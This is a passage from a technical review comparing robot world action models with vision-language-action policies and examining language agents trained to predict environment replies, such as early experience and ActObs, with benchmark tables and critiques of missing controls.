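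A perfect forecaster would not make the policy better at guessing the recorded action. At the fork, the forecaster would predict left or right at random, so the policy would match a given recording half the time. Its expected squared error would be 2, compared with 1 for cloning, but it would take a sensible path while the cloned policy would hit the wall. Forecasting probably helps less with policies that output a distribution over actions, because they can choose a side without a forecast. Schäfer and colleagues expect their argument to extend to such policies but prove it only for predictors that output a single action.

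They tested the idea on four 2D navigation tasks, with 50 human demonstrations each. Cloning needed about three times as many demonstrations on average, and up to five times, to match the inverse model. The policies received exact positions instead of images, so better visual features could not explain the difference. Another task, from the 3D video game *Bleeding Edge*, requires about 36 seconds of precise steering past 11 milestones. Cloning needed 66% more demonstrations to reach 80% success on it.

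These results concern learning from fewer demonstrations, and the tests did not change the tasks. But the theory suggests why a video generator might help in other settings. Recordings without actions can train the state predictor, and a video generator has already been trained on an enormous number of them. If its forecasts stay accurate in a new room, the inverse model only has to infer the actions that lead to the predicted states.

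### Unfamiliar scenes

*iWAM* (Kapoor, Mark and colleagues, 2026) tested Fast-WAM under larger changes and found that the lack of a forecast could matter a great deal. It compared Fast-WAM with a policy that generates the future first. Both used the same video model and action experts of the same size. One set of policies was trained on LIBERO and tested on the altered tasks of LIBERO-PRO. Another was trained on DROID, which contains 95,000 real-robot recordings from 564 scenes, and tested on pick-and-place and other manipulation tasks in scenes absent from the data.

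| Policy | LIBERO | LIBERO-PRO mean | New simulated scenes | New real scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | 97.6 | 51.3 | 9.2 | 13.3 |
| Video first, then actions | 98.5 | 54.4 | 96.7 | 80.0 |
| One pass from random noise | 98.8 | 54.9 | under 3 | not reported |
| iWAM | 99.0 | 54.0 | 93.3 | 85.0 |

The LIBERO columns are from two-stage training, in which the video model first learned to predict robot video and then stayed frozen while the action expert trained. Training both together widened the gap on LIBERO-PRO, where Fast-WAM scored 44.5% with 46% retention and the video-first policy scored 51.6% with 53% retention. On DROID, Fast-WAM did worse with two-stage training, so the table gives its result from joint training.

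Many of the failures on DROID were failures to follow instructions. When asked to put three blocks in a bowl, Fast-WAM placed at least one in 80% of trials but never all three, and in other tasks it sometimes moved unrelated objects. The same video model could forecast plausible futures in these rooms, so the network contained useful knowledge that its actions did not reflect.

The last two rows of the table cover substitutes for a finished video that take less compute. A flow-matching generator turns each sample of random noise into one particular future, normally over many steps. iWAM learns a shortcut between the noise and the future that works in both directions. In training, it converts the recorded future back into the corresponding noise, runs the video model once from that noise and feeds the activations to the action expert. When acting, it starts from fresh noise and again runs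 the video model once. With a two-step action expert, this takes about a sixth of the video-first policy's time.

Running an ordinary video model once from random noise worked on LIBERO but not on DROID. One reason is that a single step of an ordinary generator does not produce one definite future. Another is that the noise is unrelated to the recorded action. At the fork, the noise would correspond to going left in half of the examples where the expert went right, so the action expert would learn to ignore it. LIBERO's demonstrations are very similar to one another, so the mismatch does less harm there. Kapoor and colleagues found that generated futures differed from the recorded ones over ten times as much on DROID as on LIBERO.

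Other work suggests that Fast-WAM's action expert also contributes to the problem. *Faster-WAM* (Ma, Xue and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same video model and video loss, and also acts without a forecast. It replaces the 30-layer action expert with a single layer that reads a learned mixture of all the video model's layers. It also stops feeding the instruction and joint positions directly to the action expert, so this information has to pass through the video model. Faster-WAM succeeded on 78.3% of LIBERO-Plus trials, compared with 51.5% for Fast-WAM. With moved cameras, it succeeded on 76.5%, compared with 16.4%.

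The Fast-WAM figure comes from an earlier paper, but *Robust-WAM* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar 49.7%. Yan, Li and colleagues raised it to 58.9% by adding query tokens to the action expert and training them to predict DINOv3 features of future frames. The policy keeps these tokens when it acts, but it still does not have to generate video. Wang and colleagues found in their erasure tests that Fast-WAM holds information about the future that its action expert barely uses. Both changes may help the expert use more of it.

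A policy can therefore be much more robust than Fast-WAM without generating a forecast. Neither paper tested its policy on DROID, so it is unclear whether a better action expert would close the far larger gap there.

### Rankings of released systems

Most comparisons of WAMs with vision-language-action models (VLAs) use finished systems. *Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the broadest. It applies LIBERO-Plus's seven kinds of change to RoboTwin's two-armed tasks to create RoboTwin 2.0-Plus. The table gives success rates in percent for the original tasks, three of these changes, and all seven together.

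| System | Original | Camera | Robot | Background | All changes | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 92.1 | 28.9 | 36.2 | 91.3 | 74.2 | 81 |
| Motus | 87.0 | 21.6 | 85.0 | 84.4 | 71.5 | 82 |
| π0.5 | 78.4 | 45.6 | 27.6 | 71.7 | 58.6 | 75 |
| X-VLA | 65.6 | 23.2 | 65.2 | 58.6 | 53.1 | 81 |

LingBot-VA is a WAM, and Motus combines a video generator with a vision-language model. The other two are VLAs. LingBot-VA had the highest success rate under the changes, but its retention was no better than that of X-VLA, the least successful system. Most of its lead over X-VLA was already present on the original tasks.

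On LIBERO-Plus, the order was different. The next table combines results from Zhang, Li and colleagues with those that Ma, Xue and colleagues gathered to compare with Faster-WAM. Robot pretraining means training on other robot data before learning the benchmark's tasks.

| System | Starting network | Robot pretraining | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Vision-language | Yes | 96.9 | 85.7 | 88 |
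| Cosmos-Policy | Video | No | 98.5 | 82.2 | 83 |
| GE-Act | Video | Yes | 94.4 | 80.3 | 85 |
| Faster-WAM | Video | No | 98.3 | 78.3 | 80 |
| X-VLA | Vision-language | Yes | 98.1 | 71.4 | 73 |
| LingBot-VA | Video | Yes | 98.5 | 69.5 | 71 |
| π0 | Vision-language | Yes | 94.2 | 53.6 | 57 |
| Fast-WAM | Video | No | 97.6 | 51.5 | 53 |

Here π0.5 is 16 points ahead of LingBot-VA, whereas on RoboTwin 2.0-Plus it was 16 points behind. The systems built on video generators range from 51.5% to 82.2%, so whether a policy is a WAM is a poor predictor of its robustness.

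The 53.6% score for π0 comes from Fei and colleagues. Zhang, Li and colleagues ran a different implementation of the policy, which scored 69.4%. With moved cameras, it scored 61.0%, compared with 13.8% for Fei and colleagues. It did slightly worse on ordinary LIBERO, at 91.3%, so it retained 76% of that score rather than 57%. Differences between implementations of the π policies are a known problem and probably explain much of the gap. The 69.4% score is fairer to compare with π0.5, which Zhang, Li and colleagues ran with the same software, and it puts π0 level with LingBot-VA.

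The papers' scores for GE-Act differ less. Yan and colleagues report 78.0% on LIBERO-Plus, 2.3 points below the score in the table. GE-Act uses a separately trained policy for each of LIBERO's four task groups, while Faster-WAM uses one policy for all of them, so their scores are not directly comparable.

### The uneven profile of one WAM

An overall score can also hide specific weaknesses. *What Visual Representations Do World Action Models Need?* (2026) tested a WAM built on Wan2.2 that generates future video and actions together. Its overall success rate on LIBERO-Plus was 74.7%, but the rate varied widely with the kind of change. The second row shows the same WAM after the researchers added DINOv3 features of the current image and trained it to predict future features too.

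| Visual features | Lighting | Instruction | Layout | Robot | Noise | Background | Camera | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed images only | 94.3 | 91.1 | 82.4 | 77.8 | 66.6 | 62.0 | 51.2 | 74.7 |
| With DINOv3 | 98.5 | 93.8 | 83.6 | 82.5 | 86.0 | 83.9 | 64.2 | 84.0 |

The original WAM would look very robust in a test that changed only the lighting, but would appear to fail about half the time in one that moved only the camera. We could not conclude much about video prediction in general from either result, since Cosmos-Policy and Faster-WAM both succeeded about 76% of the time with moved cameras.

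Yan and colleagues argue that compressed video keeps too much detail about texture and lighting because the compressor has to rebuild the pixels. The low scores for noise and backgrounds fit that explanation, but the 94.3% score under lighting changes does not.

A system's strengths and weaknesses can also change between benchmarks. On LIBERO-Plus, LingBot-VA scored 83.0% with unfamiliar arm positions and 53.1% with new backgrounds. On RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, it scored 36.2% with unfamiliar arm positions and 91.3% with new backgrounds. The background scores probably differ because RoboTwin's training data includes many scenes with random textures and LIBERO's does not. LingBot-VA's policy included video forecasts on both benchmarks.

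### Why rankings do not isolate the prediction loss

When a WAM beats a VLA, the two usually differ in their starting network, visual features, action head and training data, as well as in whether they predict the future. Several of these differences have large effects on their own. The table gives success rates before and after changes other than simply adding a prediction loss.

| Change | Benchmark | Before | After |
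|---|---|---|---|
| Robot pretraining for Motus | RoboTwin | 77.3 | 87.8 |
| DINOv3 features added to a WAM | LIBERO-Plus | 74.7 | 84.0 |
| Altered scenes added to OpenVLA-OFT's training data | LIBERO-Plus | 67.9 | 79.5 |
| Different implementation of π0 | LIBERO-Plus | 53.6 | 69.4 |
| New action head on Fast-WAM's video model | LIBERO-Plus | 51.5 | 78.3 |

Each of these effects is more than twice the 3.5-point gap between π0.5 and Cosmos-Policy, the two best systems in the LIBERO-Plus ranking. Each is also larger than the 2.3 points that the auxiliary loss added in the matched comparison on one Qwen-based policy.

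Differences in training data could make either kind of model rank higher. Zhang, Li and colleagues attribute π0.5's robustness to its varied robot and web data, and suggest that a WAM needs less of this data because its video generator has already learned how scenes change. Their explanation is plausible and consistent with Cosmos-Policy's high score after little robot-specific training. But π0.5 and Cosmos-Policy also differ in their networks and action heads, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each kind of data contributed.

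Other comparisons of finished systems reach conflicting conclusions. *OpenWAM* (2026) reports no substantial overall gap between WAMs and VLAs, with WAMs doing better on tests that resemble the training data and VLAs on tests that do not. It also finds that enough varied pretraining data can make up for either weakness. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* reports that its own WAM, DreamZero, generalised more than twice as well as leading VLAs in real-robot tests. DreamZero is built on a 14-billion-parameter video generator and trained on a private collection of robot data, so its advantage could have several causes.

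Examining the systems' internals has not separated the causes either. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) finds that WAMs often make more progress with the target object, disturb other objects less and have more features related to the future. The paper calls this evidence associative rather than causal. It also notes that its labels for those features are weak and probabilistic, and that it covers only publicly released models in simulation.

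## Language agents that predict the results of their own alternative actions

Most of the robot policies above learned to forecast from successful demonstrations, which do not show where a wrong action would have led. A text-based agent can often find out easily by trying the wrong action in a simulated shop or household and reading the reply. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang and colleagues had agents try actions the expert had not taken, trained them to predict the results, and then trained them to copy the expert. These agents beat agents trained by imitation alone on all eight benchmarks, with a median gain of about 4 points. Later attempts to reproduce the method have had mixed results, and it is still unclear how much of the gain comes from the prediction target itself.

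### From a tried action to a training example

At each state s_i that the expert visited, the agent tries K alternative actions a_i^1, …, a_i^K and records the text s_i^j that follows each one. Zhang and colleagues call the first stage of training implicit world modelling. It minimises

L_IWM(θ) = − Σ_i Σ_j log p_θ(s_i^j | s_i, a_i^j),

and also includes the results of the expert's own actions. The same network, with the same weights θ, then learns the expert's actions by ordinary cloning, without a joint loss.

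In the earlier booking-site example, the training input is the page plus the invalid date, and the target is the next page, including its error message. Tau-Bench, a simulated customer-service task, provides a recorded example. A customer gave a name and postcode, and the expert called the function "find_user_id_by_name_zip". The agent instead called "find_user_id_by_name_and_zip", and the environment returned a message that the action was unknown.

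Some of the alternatives are actions the agent would not take by itself. On Tau-Bench, Zhang and colleagues removed the expert's tool from the agent's list before asking it for alternatives, which may be why it invented a similar tool name. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, they drew eight alternatives at random from the valid actions. In TravelPlanner, where the agent fills in an itinerary, they tried every valid action.

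For websites and search results, the agent learned to predict a model-written summary of the next page rather than the page itself. Some TravelPlanner targets include praise such as "Good start!", so predicting them partly means predicting feedback.

A network trained on expert recordings can sometimes predict results perfectly without using the action. Trying alternative actions solves this problem because the same state then appears with several actions and results, and a network that doesn't use the action predicts badly.

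But each alternative lasts only one step. The agent learns to predict the state after a mistake, but it gets no example of what to do there unless the expert also visited that state. DAgger supplies such examples, as did the suboptimal trajectories in the grid world, where the planner continued after each mistake.

### Gains over imitation alone

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion. The table gives success rates in percent for the 8B model and the range of gains across all three models. The SearchQA scores are F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer.

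| Benchmark | Task | Imitation alone | Prediction, then imitation | Gain, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Household tasks | 80.5 | 85.9 | 4.7 to 5.5 |
| ScienceWorld | Laboratory experiments | 54.7 | 57.0 | 2.3 to 5.5 |
| TravelPlanner | Itineraries | 17.2 | 25.0 | 5.5 to 8.9 |
| BFCLv3 | Calls to software tools | 16.0 | 20.0 | 2.6 to 4.0 |
| Tau-Bench | Customer service | 35.9 | 40.8 | 1.8 to 4.9 |
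| SearchQA | Questions needing several searches | 41.0 | 44.3 | 0.9 to 3.3 |
| WebShop | Online shopping | 47.3 | 58.6 | 4.6 to 18.4 |
| WebArena-Lite | Realistic websites | 4.9 | 8.5 | 2.4 to 3.6 |

Many of these gains would be unconvincing on their own. WebArena-Lite has 165 tasks, so the gains there amount to four to six more successes. The ALFWorld success rates are consistent with a test of 128 tasks. If that is the test size, the 8B model solved seven more tasks with prediction, a gain of about 5.5 points with a sampling error of nearly 5 points. Zhang and colleagues report no repeated training runs. Still, all 24 comparisons favour prediction, which would be very unlikely if prediction had no effect.

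The gain also appeared in much larger models, which were trained by updating only a small set of added weights. On WebArena-Lite, the success rate rose from 13.3% to 16.4% for a 70B Llama model and from 12.7% to 17.6% for a 72B Qwen model.

### New rooms, missing tools and other questions

Three of the benchmarks have test sets that differ from the training data in a known way. ALFWorld's test set places the tasks in rooms the agent has not seen. For SearchQA, the agents trained on questions from MuSiQue and were tested on questions from three other collections.

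In one part of BFCLv3, the tool the agent needs is missing at first. In another, the user leaves out a necessary detail, so the agent should ask for it instead of guessing. In a third, the useful information is mixed in with hundreds of irrelevant files or records.

These tests measure robustness to new tasks or layouts. The irrelevant files come closest to an altered input, but no test makes observations noisy or false, or replaces the action the agent chose. The tests therefore don't show whether the agent would cope with a corrupted web page or a command that fails at random.

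The table gives success in familiar conditions followed by success in the new ones. Retention is calculated from these figures.

| Benchmark and model | Imitation alone | Retention | Prediction, then imitation | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 3B | 78.1 → 74.2 | 95% | 83.6 → 77.3 | 92% |
| ALFWorld, 7B | 78.1 → 64.1 | 82% | 82.8 → 70.3 | 85% |
| ALFWorld, 8B | 80.5 → 63.3 | 79% | 85.9 → 78.1 | 91% |
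| BFCLv3, 3B | 21.3 → 5.3 | 25% | 25.3 → 8.9 | 35% |
| BFCLv3, 7B | 26.7 → 7.6 | 28% | 29.3 → 12.9 | 44% |
| BFCLv3, 8B | 16.0 → 6.7 | 42% | 20.0 → 7.6 | 38% |

Success in the new conditions rose in all six rows, and retention rose in four. The most impressive result is the 8B model's gain of 14.8 points in unseen rooms. If its retention had stayed at 79%, its better score in familiar rooms would have added about 4 points. The other 11 came from retaining more of that score in the new rooms. The other two models gained only 3.1 and 6.2 points there, so a gain of 14.8 is not typical.

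Success rates on BFCLv3 are low enough that a few tasks matter. The rates are consistent with 75 tasks in each of the three parts, or 225 in total. If so, the 8B model's gain of 0.9 points would be two more successes, both on tasks with a missing tool, and the 7B model's gain of 5.3 points would be 12 more, spread over all three parts. On the unfamiliar SearchQA questions, F1 rose by 2.2 to 4.9 points.

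### How many alternatives and how many demonstrations

Zhang and colleagues varied K with the 8B model. The first column of results is imitation alone.

| Benchmark | No prediction | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 45.3 | 47.7 | 54.7 | 56.2 | 58.6 |
| ALFWorld | 80.5 | 78.1 | 81.3 | 83.6 | 85.2 |

With one alternative action per state, prediction added little on WebShop and seemed to hurt slightly on ALFWorld. Most of the benefit came from trying more actions per state, as one would expect if coverage of non-expert actions matters. However, trying more actions also produces more training text, and these experiments did not control for that.

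Prediction also helped with only an eighth of the WebShop demonstrations, raising success from 25.8% to 38.3%, about as large a gain as with the full set. In the robot experiments of Ma and colleagues and of Luo, by contrast, auxiliary losses gave little or no benefit on familiar tasks with the fewest demonstrations. One possible reason is that the language agents collected several new transitions for each demonstrated action, whereas the robots' prediction losses used only the demonstrations.

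On WebShop, imitation learning on the full set of demonstrations reached 45.3%. With implicit world modelling, the agent needed half the demonstrations to beat that. Zhang and colleagues write that an eighth is enough, but this holds for their other method, self-reflection, which reached 46.9%.

### Explaining the alternatives or simply rejecting them

Self-reflection instead uses the alternative actions and their results to explain the expert's choice. The model sees what followed the expert's action and each alternative, and writes an explanation of why the expert's action was better. It then learns to produce both the explanation and the expert's action from the state alone. On a shopping task with a $20 budget, the model might explain that a $30 red shirt is over budget while a $15 blue one is within it.

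Self-reflection outperformed implicit world modelling in 13 of the 24 comparisons, did worse in 9 and tied in 2. Its advantage was largest on TravelPlanner, where it raised success by 12.8 to 15.0 points over imitation. Budgets and other constraints matter most there, and an explanation can include them explicitly. Implicit world modelling did better on WebShop with two of the three models. Agents can therefore benefit from trying alternatives without learning to predict the next observation, and often benefit more that way.

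A third method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the model to give the expert's action a higher probability than the alternatives. It uses the alternatives but not their results. With the 8B model, DPO reached 53.1% on WebShop and 82.8% on ALFWorld, gaining around half as much as implicit world modelling. Training collapsed within tens of steps, and these figures come from the best point before the collapse, so a more stable version might do better. The figures still suggest that part of the benefit may come from learning which actions the expert did not choose.

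The results of the actions seem to matter more when the model writes explanations. Zhang and colleagues also trained the model on explanations of the expert's action that were written without access to alternatives or results. Its success rate fell to 25.0% on WebShop and 74.2% on ALFWorld, both below imitation alone.

### After reinforcement learning

If an environment can check success automatically, an agent can continue training with reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues used GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones. Only the starting model differed between runs. Each cell lists results for the 3B, 7B and 8B models, in that order. The results are success rates for the first two benchmarks and F1 for SearchQA.

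| Benchmark | Started from imitation | Started from prediction and imitation | Started from self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 82.0 / 84.4 / 80.5 | 92.2 / 91.4 / 91.4 | 89.8 / 89.8 / 89.8 |
| ALFWorld | 92.2 / 91.4 / 93.8 | 97.7 / 96.9 / 97.7 | 99.2 / 97.7 / 98.5 |
| SearchQA | 44.8 / 48.6 / 47.1 | 50.0 / 51.1 / 49.8 | 46.3 / 51.4 / 51.0 |

The advantage of prediction remained after reinforcement learning. On WebShop, it narrowed from 18.4 to 10.2 points for the 3B model but grew from 4.6 to 7.0 for the 7B model. The SearchQA figures combine four question collections, and on MuSiQue alone the 7B model scored higher when it started from imitation (47.7) than from prediction (45.9).

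### Is it the prediction or the extra interaction?

An agent trained this way has read many more of the environment's replies than the baseline has. Unlike the baseline, it has also seen actions that the expert never took and learned which result follows which action. Only the last difference corresponds to an internal model of consequences.

The method with the prediction stage may also have trained for longer than the baseline. Zhang and colleagues state that both received the same number of updates, but their figures for ALFWorld don't seem to fit this. One pass over 189,279 transitions in batches of 16 takes about 11,800 updates, while two passes over the 21,031 expert actions take about 2,600. The prediction stage must have used only part of the data or run for longer than the baseline.

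Two controls that Zhang and colleagues did not run would separate these explanations. The first keeps the same states, actions and amount of text but pairs each action with the result of a different action taken elsewhere. If the agent still succeeds as often, it did not need to learn the consequences of its actions. The second trains the agent to predict only the results of the expert's actions, for the same number of updates, which would show how much predicting the results of alternative actions adds.

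Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, ran the mismatched control on a related method. They used GRPO to train a 7B model to predict the next observation, rewarding it for how closely its prediction resembled the real one and never for completing a task. They also trained one version with predictions scored against observations from other transitions, and another with rewards decided by a coin flip. The table gives ALFWorld results in percent when the prompt lists the valid actions.

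| Training | Correct predictions | Success in one attempt | At least one success in 64 attempts | Steps where no action ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 11.5 | 56.2 | 63.3 |
| True observations | 57.0 | 37.3 | 83.9 | 19.4 |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3 | 34.6 | 83.2 | 14.3 |
| Random reward | 52.8 | 30.4 | 87.2 | 19.5 |

Training on mismatched observations made the model much worse at prediction, yet it kept 89% of the gain in single-attempt success. Training with random rewards kept 73%. When the prompt did not list the valid actions, the model trained on true observations did worst of the three, at 9.0%, compared with 14.5% for mismatched observations and 14.3% for random rewards. Replacing GRPO with distillation, where the model learns from the word probabilities of a teacher that sees the next observation, gave similar results. With the actions listed, single-attempt success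 was 29.3% with true observations and 26.7% with mismatched ones.

These findings do not apply directly to early experience. The untrained model failed to execute any action on 63% of its steps, and it often repeated itself. All the trained versions did both less often, which explains a large part of the gain. In early experience, cloning probably fixes most of these problems already, since it alone raised Zhang's 8B model from 25.0% to 80.5% on ALFWorld. Che and colleagues did not test whether the further rise to 85.9% depends on correct results. This may differ between methods, since shuffling the prediction targets removed the whole gain in the robot experiments of Kim and colleagues.

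### Independent attempts

*Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt implicit world modelling with three alternative actions per state and three training seeds. It then trained the policies by behaviour cloning on only 32 demonstrations. The table gives mean success rates in percent.

| Training | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
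| Imitation | 12.0 | 4.2 | 28.4 | 11.3 |
| Prediction, then imitation | 3.1 | 2.1 | 49.6 | 9.1 |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 74.0 | 59.4 | 84.6 | 70.6 |
| Prediction, imitation, then GRPO | 76.8 | 67.2 | 86.7 | 73.2 |

Training on prediction helped the 7B model a great deal on ALFWorld but not on WebShop, and it made the 1.5B model worse on both. After GRPO, both models did better with prediction than without it on both benchmarks, though only the 1.5B model's gain on WebShop was clearly larger than the variation between seeds.

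The short imitation stage may explain the harm. On ALFWorld, Cai and colleagues had about 178 transitions to predict for every expert action to copy, while Zhang and colleagues had 9. After spending nearly all its training predicting the environment's responses, a small model may need more than 32 demonstrations to go back to producing actions. When Cai and colleagues skipped imitation and went straight to GRPO, the 1.5B model reached 13.2% on ALFWorld, compared with 71.6% for a model that had not been trained to predict.

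They also changed the prediction target while using the same pool of transitions. Suppose the agent holds a cup and heats it in a closed microwave. The next observation includes only the fact that the cup is hot. The new target is a rule of the simulation, that heating works with the door closed and the cup stays in the agent's hand. A language model writes these rules after reading related transitions from other episodes. Predicting rules instead of next observations raised the 1.5B model's score on ALFWorld from 3.1% to 24.7%. The 7B model improved only slightly when it wrote the rules itself, from 49.6% to 52.3%. So for the small model, at least, extra interaction with the environment was not enough, and the choice of prediction target made a large difference.

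*Counterfactual Distillation* (Ge, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used its own version of early experience because no official code was found. This version trained the model to predict the results of actions from its own attempts, without expert demonstrations, and then trained it with GRPO. It scored higher than GRPO alone in three of eight comparisons and lower in five, with differences from +2.8 to −5.9 points. This experiment tests prediction as preparation for reinforcement learning, but it omits the expert states from which Zhang's agents explored and the cloning that followed.

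The baselines also differ widely between studies. Zhang and colleagues report that GRPO on the untrained 8B Llama model reached 0.8% on WebShop, while Ge and colleagues reached 55.0% with the same model and algorithm.

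## Language agents that predict the environment's replies in expert transcripts

The early experience method collects new replies from the environment by trying actions other than the expert's. *Don't Mask the Environment*, by a different team (Zhang et al.), instead trains computer-terminal agents to predict the replies already in the expert's transcripts.

Immediately after imitation learning, agents that had learned to predict the environment's replies did no better than those that had not. Differences appeared only after further training with reinforcement learning. Learning to predict replies then made the smaller of two models succeed more often. It helped the larger model solve more tasks over many attempts, but made it succeed less often on a single attempt.

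### Loss masking

Standard fine-tuning uses a loss mask to exclude the terminal's replies from the loss. The mask is one for each of the agent's own tokens and zero for each token in the task description and the replies.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, presents this masking as a firm rule. The rule makes sense for a loss weighted by reward. If training treated the reply "permission denied" as one of the agent's choices, a successful episode would make the model more likely to produce that message, which the agent does not control. The guide applies the same rule to supervised fine-tuning, but the argument is weaker there because unmasking a reply only trains the model to predict what followed the command.

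Zhang and colleagues call their version ActObs. Let y_i be token i of the transcript, A the set of positions the agent wrote and O the set the terminal wrote. The loss is

L_λ = − [ Σ_{i∈A} log p_θ(y_i | y_{<i}) + λ Σ_{i∈O} log p_θ(y_i | y_{<i}) ] / ( |A| + λ|O| ).

Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary imitation, and the default, λ = 1, weights every action token and reply token equally. The denominator makes the loss a weighted average, so raising λ lowers the actions' share of the weight. With 55 action tokens and 45 reply tokens, actions make up 83% of the weight at λ = 0.25 and 55% at λ = 1.

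The table applies the two masks to part of a transcript in which an agent looks for lost changes to a website. The changes are in a Git repository, which stores successive versions of files.

| Part of the transcript | Source | Trained in ordinary imitation? | Trained in ActObs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the lost changes and merge them into master | Task | No | No |
| `git reflog` | Agent | Yes | Yes |
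| `650dba4 HEAD@{1}: commit: Move to Stanford` | Terminal | No | Yes |
| `git cherry-pick -m 1 650dba4` | Agent | Yes | Yes |
| `error: your local changes would be overwritten by cherry-pick.` | Terminal | No | Yes |

Each command comes before its reply in the transcript, so the model can use the command to predict the reply. The model needs no separate prediction head, and the deployed agent never generates the terminal's replies.

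Nobody could guess the label "Move to Stanford" from the command, so much of the loss on that line is unavoidable. The error message is more predictable for a model that has kept track of the unsaved changes. Terminals also repeat the command the agent has just typed, and the model can learn to copy it without understanding what it does.

### The training and the tests

The demonstrations were 50,000 synthetic terminal transcripts (0.71 billion tokens) written by the language model DeepSeek-V3.2. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on them for one pass, or 781 updates. They then switched off the prediction loss and trained every model with GRPO for 135 updates on 2,392 other terminal tasks. The reward depended only on whether the agent completed the task.

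The main test was Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 difficult terminal tasks that appear in neither training set. Each model attempted every task 16 times. The results use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The table gives pass@1, the percentage of all attempts that succeeded, and pass@16, the percentage of tasks solved at least once.

| Training | 4B, pass@1 | 4B, pass@16 | 8B, pass@1 | 8B, pass@16 |
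|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-only imitation | 4.5 | 16.9 | 9.2 | 24.7 |
| ActObs | 4.4 | 18.0 | 7.9 | 22.5 |
| Action-only imitation, then GRPO | 5.6 | 18.0 | 12.3 | 23.6 |
| ActObs, then GRPO | 7.2 | 19.1 | 11.0 | 27.0 |

After imitation alone, predicting replies made no difference to the 4B model's pass@1 and may have slightly harmed the 8B model, so the loss appeared useless at that stage.

After GRPO, the 4B model trained with ActObs had about 22 more successes in 1,424 attempts, a pass@1 difference of 1.6 points with a standard error of about 0.6. At pass@16, it solved only one more task.

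After GRPO, the 8B model trained with ActObs succeeded on fewer attempts than the action-only version (156 versus 175) but solved more tasks (24 versus 21). GRPO made the action-only model more reliable on tasks it could already solve, but the number of tasks it solved fell from 22 to 21. For the ActObs model, that number rose from 20 to 24.

A lead of three tasks is weak evidence. The difference of 3.4 points at pass@16 has a standard error of about 1.8, which accounts only for random variation between attempts. Each method also has only one trained checkpoint per model size, so another training run could change the ranking.

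### Code editing

The strongest result comes from aider-polyglot, a benchmark of 225 code-editing exercises in six programming languages. Neither training stage included these exercises. After GRPO, the 4B model's pass@1 was 13.9% with ActObs and 9.7% without it, a gap of more than four standard errors. Before GRPO, the ActObs model had scored slightly lower, at 1.0% against 1.4%. At 8B the gap after GRPO was smaller, 14.2% against 12.7%, and it almost disappeared when the models were allowed four attempts per exercise.

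This is evidence of robustness to new tasks. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether ActObs helps an agent recover from corrupted terminal replies or from having its commands replaced with others. All their experiments used the same model family and the same source of demonstrations.

### The weight on the prediction loss

Zhang and colleagues varied λ with the 8B model. The table gives results in percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

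| λ | After imitation, pass@1 | After GRPO, pass@1 | After GRPO, pass@4 | After GRPO, pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2 | 12.3 | 18.7 | 21.0 |
| 0.05 | 9.0 | 11.4 | 18.8 | 21.3 |
| 0.25 | 9.3 | 11.0 | 20.1 | 22.5 |
| 1 | 7.9 | 11.0 | 19.3 | 23.6 |

As the weight increased, pass@8 rose and pass@1 tended to fall. Results for neighbouring weights differ by little more than their standard errors, but the overall direction fits the trade-off in the main results. A weight of 0.25 kept the model's performance after imitation and gave about half of the eventual gain at pass@8, but it did not avoid the loss at pass@1.

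The best weight therefore depends on how people use the agent. A programmer who can run tests on eight proposed fixes may benefit from the larger weight. Someone who lets the agent make one irreversible change would prefer the action-only version of the 8B model.

### Sequential training and mismatched replies

One control trained the 8B model for one full pass on predicting replies and then for another on imitating actions. This gave it as much prediction training as ActObs and twice as many updates in total. After GRPO, its pass@16 was 23.6%, the same as without any prediction training. A 4B model trained the same way reached 16.9%, slightly below the action-only model.

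Another control used both losses for the first 100 updates and only the action loss after that. After GRPO, its pass@8 was 19.1%, compared with 23.6% when both losses continued to the end. Together, these controls suggest that later imitation can undo what the prediction loss contributes. With the early experience method, by contrast, gains from the sequential order often remained after GRPO, perhaps because it also collected the results of actions the expert had not taken.

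A model trained only to predict the environment's replies solved no tasks, and neither did one trained first on the expert's actions and then on the replies.

In the next two controls, Zhang and colleagues changed the replies. One control paired each command with a reply from another transcript, and the other replaced the replies with unrelated production logs of the same length and format. The table gives the 8B model's results after imitation.

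| Replies in training | pass@1 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|
| True replies | 7.9 | 16.1 |
| Replies from other transcripts | 3.7 | 9.0 |
| Unrelated logs | 7.9 | 16.9 |

Zhang and colleagues found that shuffling the replies halved the success rate, and concluded that correct pairing matters. But the model also reads each reply before choosing its next command. If the replies were shuffled there too, the model would have learned to choose commands without using the screen. This is consistent with its behaviour after an error, when it repeated exactly the same command 76% of the time, compared with 52% for ActObs. A better control would change only the prediction target and leave the true reply in the context.

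Predicting unrelated logs worked as well as predicting true replies at this stage, which is harder to reconcile with learning from consequences. But the advantage of ActObs appears only after GRPO, and Zhang and colleagues report no GRPO results for either control, so we can't tell whether that advantage depends on predicting the right reply.

The model trained on logs was more certain of its commands than the action-only model, while ActObs was less certain. This helps rule out the simpler explanation that ActObs was less certain because any extra prediction target reduces the weight on actions.

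### Do the two losses conflict?

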